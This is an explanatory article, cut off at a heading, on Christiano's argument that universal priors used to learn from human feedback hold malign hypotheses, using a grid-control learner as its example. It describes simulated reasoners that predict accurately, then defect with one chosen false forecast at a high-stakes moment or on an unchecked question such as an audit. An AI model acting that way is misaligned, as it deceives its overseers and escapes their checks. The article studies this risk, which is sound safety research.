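# Malign hypotheses in universal priors used to learn from human feedback

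## Universal priors and two ways of learning from human feedback

A universal prior is a probability distribution over all the programs that could explain a data sequence. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed this prior in 1964 as a general answer to the problem of induction, and many writers call it the Solomonoff prior. Machine learning theorists treat it as an idealised learner that rules out no computable explanation and favours simple ones.

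In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this ideal has a weakness. Some short programs describe whole universes, and some of those universes may contain intelligent beings who work out that someone elsewhere relies on a universal prior. These beings could predict that person's data accurately for a while, then skew the predictions to serve their own goals. A program of this kind is a malign hypothesis. The argument matters for AI systems that learn what people want from their behaviour and judgements, because such a system acts on whatever explanation of the data it has learned.

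Suppose a learner helps run a regional electricity grid. Over five years it has drafted 100,000 proposals, such as moving a repair or buying extra power for a cold evening, and one engineer has marked each of them "approve" or "reject". The engineer is the demonstrator, the human whose actions, ratings or answers the learner receives. Now the learner faces a proposal with much higher stakes, which would irreversibly replace the control software of the whole grid overnight. It has to act on what it has learned from the engineer's ratings.

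### How the prior weighs explanations

Write 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, so that the ratings so far form a string x. Every candidate program may read the proposals, and its job is to print the ratings. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program whatever. The universal prior then gives x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output on U begins with x,

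where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, spells out a proviso: only minimal programs count, those with no shorter opening segment that already makes U print x. Without it the sum would count the same program again with every possible string of junk on the end.

In this formula, M(x) is the probability that U prints x when fed fair coin flips as its program, since the first ℓ flips match a particular ℓ-bit program with probability 2^(−ℓ). *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* builds the whole theory on this interpretation. Random data would be unpredictable, but the output of random code tends to have a pattern, because a given short program is far more likely to come up than a given long one. A preference for simplicity therefore follows from ignorance about the code.

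To predict the next rating, the learner divides: the probability of an approval is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added. Pretend that only three programs print x, one of 3 bits and two of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32, which sum to 6/32. If the 3-bit program and one of the 5-bit programs go on to print 1, the probability of an approval is 5/32 divided by 6/32, or 5/6. (In the full prior some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than one. Neth describes a rescaling that repairs this.)

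Hypotheses may also deal in probabilities, and here the learner follows Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior weight of each hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the data. For two hypotheses A and B this yields

posterior odds of A to B = 2^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)) × A(x)/B(x),

where A(x) is the probability that A gave to the ratings observed. If both fitted the ratings equally well, the last factor is 1 and only the difference in length remains. Let A take 1,000 bits and B 1,010. The odds are 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, before the first rating, and they are still 1,024 to 1 after the hundred-thousandth. Shared success never moves them. A difference in success does, and quickly: if B puts probability 0.9 on each rating the engineer in fact gives and A only 0.8, B gains about 0.17 bits per rating and overtakes A at the 59th.

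A string's weight depends on the length of the programs that produce it and, as Neth notes, on how many there are. Together, 1,024 different programs of 1,010 bits give a string as much weight as a single program of 1,000 bits.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the reference machine is the universal computer, or programming language, used to measure it. Different machines give different priors, but only up to a constant factor. If a translator of c bits lets machine U run programs written for machine V, no program need be more than c bits longer on U than on V. With endless data the predictors come to agree despite this difference, but with finite data they may not. Neth gives the example of a learner that sees a row of zeros. On a natural machine "zeros for ever" is shorter than "ten zeros, then ones", but on a machine with perverse basic operations the order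 is reversed, and a learner that uses it may expect a one next. Even a 100-bit translator, about a dozen characters of code, can allow a hypothesis's weight to change by a factor of 2^100, roughly 10^30, so any claim about that weight depends on the choice of machine.

No computer can calculate M(x), because it would have to know whether each program ever prints x. Alan Turing's result on the halting problem rules out a general method for telling. A computer can still approach M(x) from below by running all programs side by side and adding 2^(−ℓ) each time one of them prints x. The total never falls, but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is. Neth argues that this undercuts the reassurance that the choice of reference machine eventually stops mattering, because computable approximations to different universal priors do not always converge. On that view, no method can both run on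 a computer and guarantee eventual agreement.

The prior contains the truth if one of its programs generates the ratings, or the right probabilities for them. This assumes that the engineer, the grid and the wiring together behave as some program could. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that Bayesian learners in general have guarantees only for environments that match something in their prior. A universal prior meets this condition if the world is computable, and the weight of the true program then limits the learner's total error. The true program may still have far less weight than a shorter program that has made the same predictions so far. If the learner really ran the uncomputable prior, and its actions affected the ratings, no program could reproduce that world exactly, so the prior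 would not contain the truth.

### Predicting the engineer and interpreting the engineer

A learner can use its hypotheses in two ways. In prediction use, it forecasts what the demonstrator will do or say next. The grid learner would estimate the probability that the engineer approves the new software, and go ahead if it is high enough. This depends only on what the programs output, not on how they produce it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend this approach for induction in general. They argue that models satisfy our wish to understand, but good decisions need only good predictions, and that any problem of inductive inference can be recast as predicting a sequence.

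In interpretation use, the learner infers the demonstrator's values from what the demonstrator does or says, then judges proposals by those values. The engineer may not know whether the new software is safe, and a perfect forecast of the engineer's rating would reproduce that ignorance. A learner that knew what the engineer cared about could instead use its own knowledge of software to judge the proposal.

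But now it matters a great deal how the hypothesis models the engineer. One program might model the engineer as someone who cares about keeping hospitals supplied and sometimes misreads a forecast. Another might model someone who cares about avoiding complaints and misreads nothing. The two programs could agree on all 100,000 ratings and still give opposite advice about the software. The next rating also exposes a bad prediction, whereas a wrong account of someone's values can survive any number of ratings that it predicts correctly.

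In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) worked out an early and unusually pure case of interpretation use. He set out to define a goal for an AI system with mathematical precision. "Indirect normativity", Nick Bostrom's term, broadly means specifying a process that would settle what is valuable instead of listing the valuable things. As the announcement and discussion in *Formalizing value extrapolation* describe it, Christiano's process starts from recorded neuroimaging data about one person. A brute-force search looks for a simple model that explains the recordings, and the result, H, stands in for the person's brain. The definition then places H in a hypothetical environment with T, an idealised computer of unlimited power. There the simulated person can think for as long as it takes, make the surroundings pleasant, create colleagues and study simulated worlds.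 At the end the process outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to make that number high. The AI only has to reason about what the process would probably output, without ever running it.

Christiano did not think the proposal adequately solved the control problem, but claimed that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

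One commenter questioned whether an AI could get any practical guidance from such a definition. The commenter imagined replacing the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash of them, a short scrambled code from which a long enough search could recover the originals. The definition would still pick out the same person, but an AI that couldn't break the code couldn't work out from it even that torture is bad. The reply was that the AI could use the models people already have of one another, or ask people. That is a fair answer to the worry about guidance, but it doesn't change the search for H. The search selects a model because it fits the scanner's readings, and the definition then treats that model as the person. If the model fits the readings for some reason other than representing the person, its contents still determine what the AI should want.

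### The intended model and its length

The designers of the grid learner hope it will arrive at the intended model, which explains the ratings as those of the actual engineer reading actual proposals in the real world. This sounds like the simplest explanation, and people can state it in one sentence because they already know about the world and the engineers in it. A program in the prior can't rely on that shared knowledge, so it has to include a description of the world and the engineer.

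The program must first describe a world by giving laws of nature and starting conditions, from which the Earth and eventually the engineer develop as the program runs. Then it needs a bridge rule, the part of a hypothesis that says where in a world the learner's data come from and how they are encoded. The laws may be fairly compact, but the bridge rule is harder to keep short, because the laws don't refer to engineers and the program has to locate one desk in the immense history they produce. Singling out one item among N takes about log₂ N bits if nothing marks it out. One person among eight billion takes about 33 bits and one second since the Big Bang about 59, not counting the bits needed to pick out the planet. The rule must also specify which event counts as a 1, using terms for fields and particles but none for keys or fingers.

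A rule of thumb such as "approve whatever costs less than last year" might fit in a few hundred bits, so for a short stream of ratings it would outweigh a model of a whole world. But it misses the week when the engineer had flu and the months of caution after a blackout, and each exception added to correct it makes the program longer. Suppose a model of the world assigns probability 0.99 to each rating the engineer in fact gives, and the rule of thumb assigns 0.90. The world model then gains about 0.14 bits per rating, or nearly 14,000 bits over the whole stream. It outweighs the rule of thumb if specifying the world and its bridge rule takes fewer than that many extra bits. Long records of feedback therefore favour hypotheses that describe whole universes, including some that nobody intended.

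Christiano had seen part of this difficulty four months before publishing the work on indirect normativity. Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011) discusses the possibility that the shortest specification of a human being is a description of the universe. That would do no harm if the specification were used only for prediction. Interpretation also requires identifying which part of the program is the engineer and what the engineer wants, and a program that merely contains the engineer along with everything else does not identify either.

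A hypothesis can describe the world correctly and still have the wrong bridge rule. One rule might locate the ratings in the engineer's decisions, and another in the file where the computer stores them. Both produce the same string as long as the equipment works, but the new control software would overwrite that file with approvals. A hypothesis with the first rule predicts what the engineer will think of the plan, while one with the second predicts an approval whatever the engineer thinks. If the second rule is ten bits shorter and the hypotheses are otherwise alike, the learner still favours the second hypothesis by 1,024 to 1 when it has to decide, because both predicted the past five years of ratings equally well.

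## What makes a hypothesis malign

The hypothesis that reads the ratings from a computer file would lead the grid learner to install the new software, but only by accident, since nobody in that hypothesis wants it installed. A malign hypothesis is a program containing beings who choose its output in order to influence whoever uses the prior, and those beings might want the software installed.

A program can simulate a world and the beings in it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) lists four programs that would predict what a person types next. One simulates the person and their surroundings, another the whole Earth, and a third our universe from its beginning, and each reads off what the person types. The fourth simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours, and reads off what the person types in their simulation. The prior penalizes a program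 only for its length, not its running time, and a universe with simpler laws than ours might take fewer bits to describe. The inhabitants of that universe control what the program reads, so if they want the person's AI to do something, they can alter their simulation at the right moment.

To show how an indirect program can be shorter than a direct one, Xu imagines a version of Python in which every letter or digit outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. Printing "Hello, world!" directly then takes 67 characters. Python's exec command runs code placed in quotation marks, where nothing needs repeating. Printing the same text through exec takes 66 characters, and the saving grows quickly for longer programs. The shortest program for nearly any task in this language is therefore ordinary Python inside an exec call. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, those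 programs would bypass them.

### The premise about length

Christiano's argument needs the premise that, for some strings, it takes fewer bits to specify a reasoner who decides to output the string than to specify the process the designers had in mind as its source, called the intended generator. For the grid learner's data, the intended generator is the intended model. When the premise holds for a string, programs with reasoners in them supply most of the string's weight, unless a great many natural programs, in which nobody is trying to influence the prior, are nearly as short as the intended generator.

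Suppose that the engineer would reject the new control software and, for simplicity, that every program is deterministic. Let x1 be the 100,000 ratings so far followed by an approval of the software, and x0 the same ratings followed by a rejection. The intended model prints x0. A natural way to print x1 is to add an exception to the intended model for proposal 100,001. Specifying that proposal takes about 17 bits, so the modified program has about 1/130,000 of the intended model's weight. If these were the only two programs, the learner would assign a rejection a probability of nearly 1. Suppose there is also a program exactly as long as the intended model, in which reasoners have printed the same 100,000 ratings and decide to print a 1 next. The probability of an approval is then about one half. If the reasoners' program is ten bits shorter than the intended model, the probability is 99.9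 per cent.

The premise can also hold without giving the reasoners control. If their program is ten bits longer than the intended model, it still supplies over 99 per cent of the weight of x1, but the learner assigns approval a probability of only about one in a thousand.

The premise that a malign program is shorter than the intended generator may well fail for most strings. It is most likely to hold when the intended generator is long, because a rival program can use many bits to specify a universe, or to specify a reasoner directly, and still be shorter. Specifying a reasoner directly also takes bits for its goals, whereas a program that simulates a universe doesn't have to list any goals, because the beings that evolve there acquire their own.

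### Mistakes that somebody has chosen

An ordinary wrong hypothesis makes mistakes wherever its simplifications happen to fail. The rule of thumb that approves whatever costs less than last year misjudges proposals of every size, and most of these mistakes do little harm. The reasoners in a malign hypothesis can choose to make their one mistake on the control software. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), an outline of research on learned systems that contain goal-directed processes of their own, gives this as a reason not to trust a prior with decisions even if it is nearly the best possible for prediction, since a rare error can be catastrophic if an adversary selects it. One error in 100,001 ratings barely affects average accuracy, so the outline suggests a measure of accuracy that accounts for how much each error matters.

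The same outline uses "malign hypothesis" more broadly, for any hypothesis with catastrophic output, whether or not anything in it has goals. That would include the computer-file hypothesis, which is dangerous but has no reasoners behind it. The narrower meaning keeps the focus on reasoners, which are the specific subject of Christiano's argument.

Deceptive systems that arise in training also have goals, but they come about differently from malign hypotheses. In the usual account, a system early on acquires a goal that happens to correlate with high scores. As it learns more about the world, it raises its scores by hiding the goal, then pursues it openly once it is in use. A universal prior contains every program from the start, and the data only change their relative weights, so nothing develops this way. A trained system might also attack the hardware it runs on, for example by accessing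 memory in a pattern that flips neighbouring bits, whereas the reasoners in a malign hypothesis can act only through the program's output.

Real-world tampering with the feedback is a separate problem. If a contractor bribes the engineer, or a virus flips some of the stored ratings, the learner receives bad data, and the intended model would have to include the bribe or the virus to predict those ratings. Changing the prior can't fix this, because every hypothesis has to fit the same corrupted ratings.

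The two problems could still work together. A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* imagines a villain in the real world and a reasoner inside a hypothesis who strike a bargain by simulating each other, without communicating. The villain feeds a specific string of bits into the learner's data. The reasoner's hypothesis predicts the string perfectly and gains weight, and the reasoner repays the villain by steering the learner. If the string is 50 bits long and the competing hypotheses can only guess at each bit, the odds in favor of the reasoner's hypothesis rise by a factor of 2^50, or about a quadrillion.

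### Does turning malign make a program longer?

An obvious objection is that the prior should favour honest programs over malign ones, because the honest ones would always be shorter. A predictor that gets the first N bits right and then turns malign seems to need everything an honest predictor needs, plus an instruction to turn.

The objection is correct for a program with a hard-coded switch. "Follow the intended model, but approve proposal 100,001" is 17 bits longer than "follow the intended model" because it also has to encode the switch.

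Xu replies that the program needs no instruction telling the reasoners to turn. It specifies some laws of nature, a starting state and an output channel, which is the part of the simulated universe from which the program reads its bits. The reasoners who evolve in that universe plan to print true ratings first and a false one later because doing so serves their goals. Similarly, a program that simulates our own universe would produce a good deal of bank fraud without any code that mentions it. Keeping the reasoners honest might even take extra code to stop them from acting on their goals.

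This reply answers the objection as stated, but it doesn't show that malign programs are short. A malign program competes with the intended model, which is an entirely different program, and either could be longer.

Goal-directed hypotheses may be no longer than plain predictors, even if they need goals and an ability to plan as well as a model of the world. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls a version of the claim that they must be longer "exactly wrong", on the grounds that nobody knows how to prove it. If the data come from a world with people in it, a good predictor already has to describe goals and planning, so these may add no length. A short piece of inserted code might also be enough to turn any hypothesis treacherous, in which case the two kinds would never differ much in length.

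The point about shared description is the stronger of the two. Even if the malign version were only 20 bits longer, the honest version would have about a million times its prior weight, so keeping the inserted code short would help a malign hypothesis much less than it seems to. The grid engineer's ratings, however, do come from someone with goals and plans, and any model of the engineer has to include those goals and plans.

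Part of the objection still holds. Anything the reasoners work out while the program runs, including the engineer's habits and the date of the big decision, adds nothing to the program's length. But an output channel can carry only one string at a time, and many learners in many universes might be worth influencing. If the reasoners use a channel to imitate this engineer's ratings, they can't also use it to imitate someone else's. Their weight for any one learner depends on how many targets they must divide it among.

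### Harm with and without a false prediction

When the learner uses a program for prediction, it benefits from true forecasts, whatever the reasoners' motives. To do harm, the reasoners normally have to defect by making the program print a false forecast. If that forecast gave the engineer's actual rating zero probability, the hypothesis is eliminated as soon as the learner receives the rating. The reasoners would therefore wait for an occasion when one false forecast is enough, such as the overnight replacement of the grid's software. They could also choose a forecast that nobody will ever check. For example, if the program predicts that the engineer would reject an audit of the learner, the learner never proposes one, and the engineer never gets the chance to approve it.

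Self-fulfilling forecasts are an exception. If the engineer sees the learner's forecasts and tends to go along with them, forecasting approval or rejection may bring about that outcome. Reasoners could then pick whichever outcome they preferred without ever making a false forecast.

Malign hypotheses have a much easier task when the prior is used to interpret human behavior. A commenter on Christiano's argument imagined an AI that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behavior. In this scenario, an alien superintelligence called Mu has strong incentives to simulate the AI. The AI may then conclude that an apparent human is really a "muman", which only pretends to be human and has Mu's values.

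In the grid case, the muman would rate every proposal exactly as the engineer does, including in the week of the flu. The muman hypothesis therefore fits all 100,000 ratings as well as the intended model does, and it will fit the next 100,000 equally well. As with the rival bridge rules, the ratings can't distinguish the two hypotheses, so only their lengths matter. If the muman hypothesis is shorter, the learner concludes that the one it is supposed to serve wants whatever Mu wants, and it tries to provide that.

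Even without Mu, the ratings can fit the wrong values, such as a wish to avoid complaints. That ambiguity is dangerous even when nobody exploits it. With a muman, somebody exploits it by choosing wrong values for the learner to find.

A learner that already knew its goals could avoid the problem by acting as if it were outside Mu's simulation, even if it thought it was almost certainly inside. This would make sense because a copy of it outside could affect far more of what it cares about than the copies inside could. The grid learner can't reason this way because it is still trying to learn its goals. It could try to disregard every hypothesis that involves a simulation, but its designers would first have to define formally which programs those are, which is hard.

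Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes the same weakness in designs that direct an AI to do what its programmers really want. Such an AI has to identify the programmers as the cause of the keystrokes it receives, so anyone who can change its beliefs about that cause can change what it tries to do. Arbital advises particular caution about designs in which a belief about the environment can lead to catastrophe without any check through an input that people control directly. The superintelligence can cause this harm without sending the AI anything, because the AI is influenced by its own model of the superintelligence.

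A comment on the Arbital page traces the idea of manipulating an AI through simulations to Rolf Nelson. He discussed the reverse case, in which a friendly AI might use simulations to influence an unfriendly one.

Xu also discusses a last-resort proposal, which the essay credits to Christiano and calls a "hail mary". If humanity were desperate enough to try anything, it could use the universal prior to construct a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is, and let that function control the entire future. This is interpretation use with everything at stake and no later ratings to reveal a mistake. Xu expects reasoners to care a great deal about such a decision, so the result would probably represent the values of some simulated universe. Human values might still be partly represented if civilisations can bargain without ever meeting.

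Christiano's earlier search for H looks vulnerable in the same way, since reasoners could reproduce the brain recordings perfectly. A commenter on Xu's essay argues that an AI can use induction only as a tool for pursuing goals it already has. But if it gets its goals by applying a universal prior to its experiences, for instance by learning a model of a human, it seems vulnerable again.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

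Some simulated beings might never defect. Xu speculates about beings that want only to predict well, and leaves open whether they would be malign. If they output true ratings because they value accuracy, the definition excludes them, and a learner used for prediction could rely on them indefinitely. But they might also want our universe to be more predictable, and so nudge the engineer towards approving everything. The definition would then include them, because they would be choosing their output for its influence.

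When the prior is used for interpretation, even the beings with no wish to influence anyone could mislead the learner. The learner might mistake them for its demonstrator and conclude that the demonstrator wants accurate predictions. It would then treat the grid only as something to forecast. So a hypothesis can do serious harm without being malign. Conversely, a hypothesis is malign if it contains reasoners who intend to defect, even if they never find an occasion to and the learner gets only good forecasts from them.

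Simulators who share human values are harder to place. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposes a formal definition that leaves them out. Let A be the learner, O its observations, and M an agent that could exist in a much simpler world. M is malign with respect to A if M has different goals from A and

p(q | O) < p(q_M | O),

where q is the real world and q_M is a world in which M simulates all of A's observations in order to influence A. In words, the learner finds it more probable that M is deceiving it than that it is in the real world.

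A definition that requires different goals fits the ordinary meaning of "malign", but the designers can't tell from the ratings which reasoners mean well. Benevolent simulators might also overrule the engineer on the control software because they think they know better, and the learner would then follow them instead of the person it was supposed to learn from. So even if the word doesn't fit benevolent simulators well, it seems safer to count them as malign.

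The inequality causes a different problem because it makes malignity depend on weight. Adding a few bits to a program could change it from malign to harmless by definition, even though the reasoners in it and their plans stayed the same. It is better to separate the question of whether a hypothesis is malign from the question of how much influence it has.

Finally, the demonstrator might be the manipulator. A commenter on *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* imagines somebody asking a model to predict what Dr Nefarious, a real agent who wants to manipulate other agents' models, will do. Dr Nefarious controls the prediction if it is right and can use it to manipulate the person who asked, but a prediction that doesn't depend on what Dr Nefarious does is useless.

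If Dr Nefarious were the engineer, an accurate model of the ratings would contain a simulated being who chooses the output to influence the learner. That model would fit the definition of a malign hypothesis, even though it is the intended one. The definition therefore needs an exception so that a program does not count as malign merely because it correctly models a manipulative demonstrator. The designers could deal with Dr Nefarious by appointing another engineer, but that would not remove malign hypotheses, because reasoners could imitate the new engineer just as well.

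## How simulated reasoners would come to steer the learner

Nobody sends the reasoners any ratings to imitate. From inside their own universe they would have to work out that a grid learner somewhere relies on a universal prior, what its engineer has approved and rejected, and how to get that record into the output of the program that contains them. Christiano's 2016 argument describes how this could happen. It comes down to six premises:

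1. Some very short programs run universes rich enough for life.
2. In some of these universes, beings with goals evolve and spread until they control most of what happens.
3. The beings discover that their physics is simple in some formal language, and conclude that their behaviour affects any universal prior that measures length in a similar language.
4. They work out the simplest ways of reading bits out of their universe, and take control of the ones they can.
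5. They look for places where someone uses such a prior to make important decisions, and broadcast data that resemble the streams feeding those decisions.
6. When a false bit would gain them more than continued accuracy, they send one.

If all six hold for the grid learner, beings in a simple universe simulate many others, come across ours, and find an engineer whose ratings will soon determine which software runs a regional grid. They write the engineer's 100,000 ratings, in order, into some feature of their world and add an approval of the control software at the end. A program that runs their universe and reads that feature then prints this sequence, x1.

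*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* likens the argument to an existence claim. One simple universe whose inhabitants want to influence ours is enough, even if most civilisations are too complicated or have no interest in doing so. Showing that most universes fail at some step therefore reduces the total weight of the remaining programs but does not refute the argument.

### Simple universes with life in them

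Christiano expected that Turing machines with only two to four states could probably run physical universes hospitable to life. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes according to a table of rules, and the more states it has, the larger the table. Conway's Game of Life shows how much a few rules can do. It is an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead, and whether a cell is live at the next step depends only on whether it is live now and how many of its eight neighbours are. People have built working computers out of its patterns, though it is a guess that intelligent life would ever evolve there.

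The universal prior does not penalize running time, so a program may simulate a universe for billions of years to print a few bits. This seems like a strange detour for a learner that only has to predict one engineer. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the intuition that nobody should have to think about aliens to predict humans well.

Xu's clumsy version of Python, which makes programs ten times as long but has an exec shortcut, shows why the detour could be shorter. Xu adds that a shortcut would exist even without exec, because a programmer could write an interpreter for a better language in the clumsy one and then write everything else in the better language. If the interpreter took 90,000 characters, a program that takes n characters in the better language would take 90,000 + n with the interpreter and 10n when written directly in the clumsy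 language. Using the interpreter would therefore be shorter for any program where n is more than 10,000.

In Christiano's argument, the simple universe plays the role of the interpreter. The intended model has to pick out the engineer's desk in terms of fields and particles, which are poorly suited to the task. Reasoners would look on their own for data that feed important decisions, so a program that contains them doesn't need to describe those data. The analogy is only partial, because the reasoners have plans for what they pass on, unlike exec, which runs whatever code it receives.

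If reasoners evolve, the program needs no extra code for their goals or planning. Specifying a universe that can support life does take bits, but Christiano replies that the intended model must specify one too, since the engineer is alive. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* points out that if the program instead contained a definition of intelligence, it could use that definition to locate the learner directly and skip the other universe. The essay adds that life probably has to evolve fairly early, because a program may need many bits to specify a very late moment.

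### Why the inhabitants would take an interest

In 2021 Christiano retold the argument as a story in which the reasoners are our own distant descendants. After perhaps a billion years of physics, they find that a Turing machine with 22 states describes their whole universe. They have simulated astronomical numbers of civilisations, and they know that about one in a million of these defines a universal prior with something like Turing machines. They don't consider Turing machines a deep or natural kind of simplicity, so when such a small one describes their universe, they take it as a clue that they may exist inside somebody's reasoning about such a prior.

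The clue isn't proof, because their universe might be simple for some other reason, and they couldn't determine the reason by any measurement. But a civilisation that controls a universe doesn't have to be sure of a possibility before devoting a tiny fraction of its resources to it, and it may care about what happens in other worlds.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests that wanting to influence every mathematically possible universe may be a philosophical mistake. If so, the wisest civilisations would not try. This would reduce but not eliminate the reasoners who try to steer the learner, and the argument needs only some civilisations to make the mistake. Christiano argues more generally that an outsider can seldom rule out that a civilisation will do something it has a plausible reason to do, and that if the chance of it adopting a strategy is one in a thousand,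 this adds only about ten bits to a program's effective length.

A harder problem is that what the reasoners do in their universe has no causal effect on the user. Nobody runs all the programs in a universal prior, and the user only estimates what they would print. The reasoners' effort is therefore worthwhile only if the user's estimate depends on what they would decide, and if they count that dependence as a reason to act. Christiano accepts that the argument is weaker if few beings reason this way and fails if none do. As a partial repair, he suggests that the user might simulate the early history of some civilisations to see whether they commit themselves to broadcasting. Making the commitment would then causally affect the user's beliefs.

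### Can they find a channel they cannot see?

To influence a program's output, the reasoners have to know what the program reads. In Xu's example from our own universe, the prior includes a program that simulates our world and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there isn't. Anyone who can move iron to the Moon can control its output. The program has very little weight because "iron", "Moon" and "2100" all take many bits to define, so reasoners would prefer to influence simpler programs. Inhabitants of the Game of Life might reason that a rule is simpler if it reads cells that were live at the start, and if it reports a cell's state rather than its opposite.

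In 2021 the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen objected that inhabitants of a program can't know which parts of their universe it reads to make its predictions. In his version of a Turing machine, an input tape supplies random bits, the universe runs on work tapes, and the machine writes its predictions on an output tape. The machine never reads the output tape back, so nothing printed there affects the universe, and no experiment inside the universe can reveal what has been printed or which events make the machine print. Two machines with equal weight in the prior could run the same universe, with one printing 1 wherever the other prints 0.

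A machine with ten states, two work tapes and an input tape, each tape showing a 0 or a 1 where the machine reads it, can be in 10 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 80, situations. Its output rule specifies whether it writes a 0, a 1 or nothing in each situation, so there are 3^80, or roughly 10^38, possible rules. Physicists who had discovered every law of this universe would still have no evidence about any of the rule's 80 entries, and greater intelligence wouldn't help them guess, because the entries are uniformly random.

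Cohen allowed the simulated reasoners to infer that, if they exist because somebody uses their machine for prediction, its output so far must have matched some real stream of data. Whatever they have been doing has therefore worked, so the sensible policy is to carry on. The inference also counts against the simple places that Xu and Christiano would have them use. A program that has kept its weight over a long stream of data is probably one of the simplest that prints those data. If the data came from a simple place in its universe, a much simpler program could probably have printed them.

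The output more likely depends on complicated things, such as the affairs of the society itself. To change it, a few enthusiasts would have to interfere with what everyone else values, and the others would object. At best, the enthusiasts might try to make their world develop the way they want an observer to expect the observer's own world to develop. Cohen's example is rewarding virtue, in case someone is watching and can be persuaded that virtue is rewarded. Such a vague influence could not produce 100,000 particular ratings and then an approval.

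Cohen thought that rational simulated beings wouldn't just guess the output rule and act on the guess. An agent that wants reward, offered either a certain 0.9 or an even chance of 0 or 1, takes the 0.9. It does not toss a coin to decide whether to treat the gamble as a sure 1. Rebuilding part of a universe to suit one guessed output rule out of 10^38 seems no more reasonable. A program could contain extra code that gives its inhabitants superstitions about a sacred place that happen to be true, but then the influence would come from the extra code, which makes the program longer and so lowers its prior probability.

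Christiano replied that the intended model needs a lucky output rule just as much. The engineer's keyboard is an ordinary object in a universe, and the people who made it weren't thinking about output tapes. None of the 3^80 small rules reads a keyboard, because a machine needs many more states to find the keyboard and turn key presses into bits. Christiano therefore compared the fraction of these larger rules that read this particular keyboard with the fraction that read something an advanced civilisation could have prepared. He supposed a fraction of 2^−1000 for an ordinary camera on Earth and 2^−600 for the highest-energy events in the universe. On those figures, rules that output ratings encoded in high-energy events would have 2^400 times as much prior weight as rules that output ratings typed at a keyboard, before allowing for the other learners the reasoners want to influence. The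 reasoners don't have to know that a channel works, as long as they are more likely to hit a working channel than the keyboard is to be one.

He illustrated this with the Game of Life. An output rule that read data from a hard drive in such a universe would have to follow and decode tiny differences in magnetisation as they moved across the lattice at high speed. A civilisation that knew it lived in the Game of Life could, with an enormous feat of engineering, control a single cell over many consecutive steps, and a rule that reported that cell's state would be far shorter.

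The symmetry between 0 and 1 matters little. It halves the chance that a prepared channel works, but it halves the keyboard's chance too. It also can't turn the reasoners' approval into a rejection. Suppose they encode x1 in flashes of light, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that reads the frequencies the wrong way round prints the opposite of every rating, so the learner discards it within a few proposals, and the programs that survive all print an approval at the end.

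Christiano also argued that the reasoners need not rely on a single guess. The same civilisation exists in every program that runs its universe, whichever part of the universe that program reads as output, and its work has to succeed in only some of those programs. It can put the ratings into high-energy flashes, arrange star-sized clumps of matter to match them, build a quadrillion cameras pointed at copies of the ratings, and control the region where its universe began. It can ignore most output rules, because they read things that nobody could control. Cohen's advice to carry on as before applies to programs that have been printing successfully for some time, whereas Christiano's reasoners aim at channels that have not yet started. The intended model's bridge rule also starts this way, with nothing to read until the engineer rates the first proposal.

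He conceded that the reasoners are at a disadvantage because they live much later in their universe's history than the first cameras, and because their world contains more interesting things for a rule to read instead. He thought both effects were small, but called his overall conclusion tentative.

Christiano has the stronger argument about ignorance. Reasoners who can't see the output will fail in almost every program that contains them, but the prior adds up weight over all those programs, and a keyboard also fails in almost all of them. The size of the reasoners' advantage is uncertain, because 2^−1000 and 2^−600 are suppositions and nobody has counted output rules for any universe remotely like ours.

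Cohen came to accept that some output rules need fewer states than others, and that beings who write a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere make their machine slightly more likely to print it. He then turned to a different rival, a program without reasoners that directly selects data streams that matter to decision-makers. Like the reasoners, it would have the advantage of ignoring everything unimportant, but it would never defect. Christiano had argued that describing a universal prior inside itself takes far more bits than describing a simple universe. Cohen answered that reasoners who want to select the same streams face a similar overhead. Christiano doubted that the direct program could win, because for any rule that finds important data streams, he expected a simpler rule to find something a civilisation could have put there on purpose. By the end, both were relying on rough estimates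 of program length.

### Channels that open too early or run too fast

The simplest output rule in the Game of Life might read one cell from the first step onwards. By the time anybody evolved, the program would have printed a huge number of bits that nobody chose, and these would not match the engineer's ratings. In our universe, most simple places to read from are probably too far away for our signals to reach.

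Xu reports Christiano's answer that the intended model has the same difficulty. That model also runs through most of history before the engineer rates anything, so both kinds of program have to specify when to start. Some large numbers also take very few bits to write, so "start at step 10^100" is hardly longer than "start at step 0".

The reasoners may even do better than the intended model here, because they can make sure they are ready at a round-numbered step, whereas the engineer's first rating could fall on any step. The worry about very late moments is therefore strongest for moments that are also arbitrary. A program could avoid the issue by waiting for a trigger, an improbable pattern at a specified place, which a civilisation could produce whenever it was ready. The intended model could also use a trigger, perhaps the signal that switches the learner on.

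Speed is a separate obstacle. If a rule reads a cell at every tick of the universe's clock, no one inside the universe could simulate the engineer's next decision between ticks. But the reasoners could work out all the ratings beforehand and play them back at full speed. Xu grants that some channels may still be impossible to control, because physics may prevent any machine from changing a cell at every tick. The reasoners would then move to the simplest channel they could control. This would put them at a real disadvantage, since the rule for a slower or more complicated channel takes more bits.

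### Getting hold of the ratings

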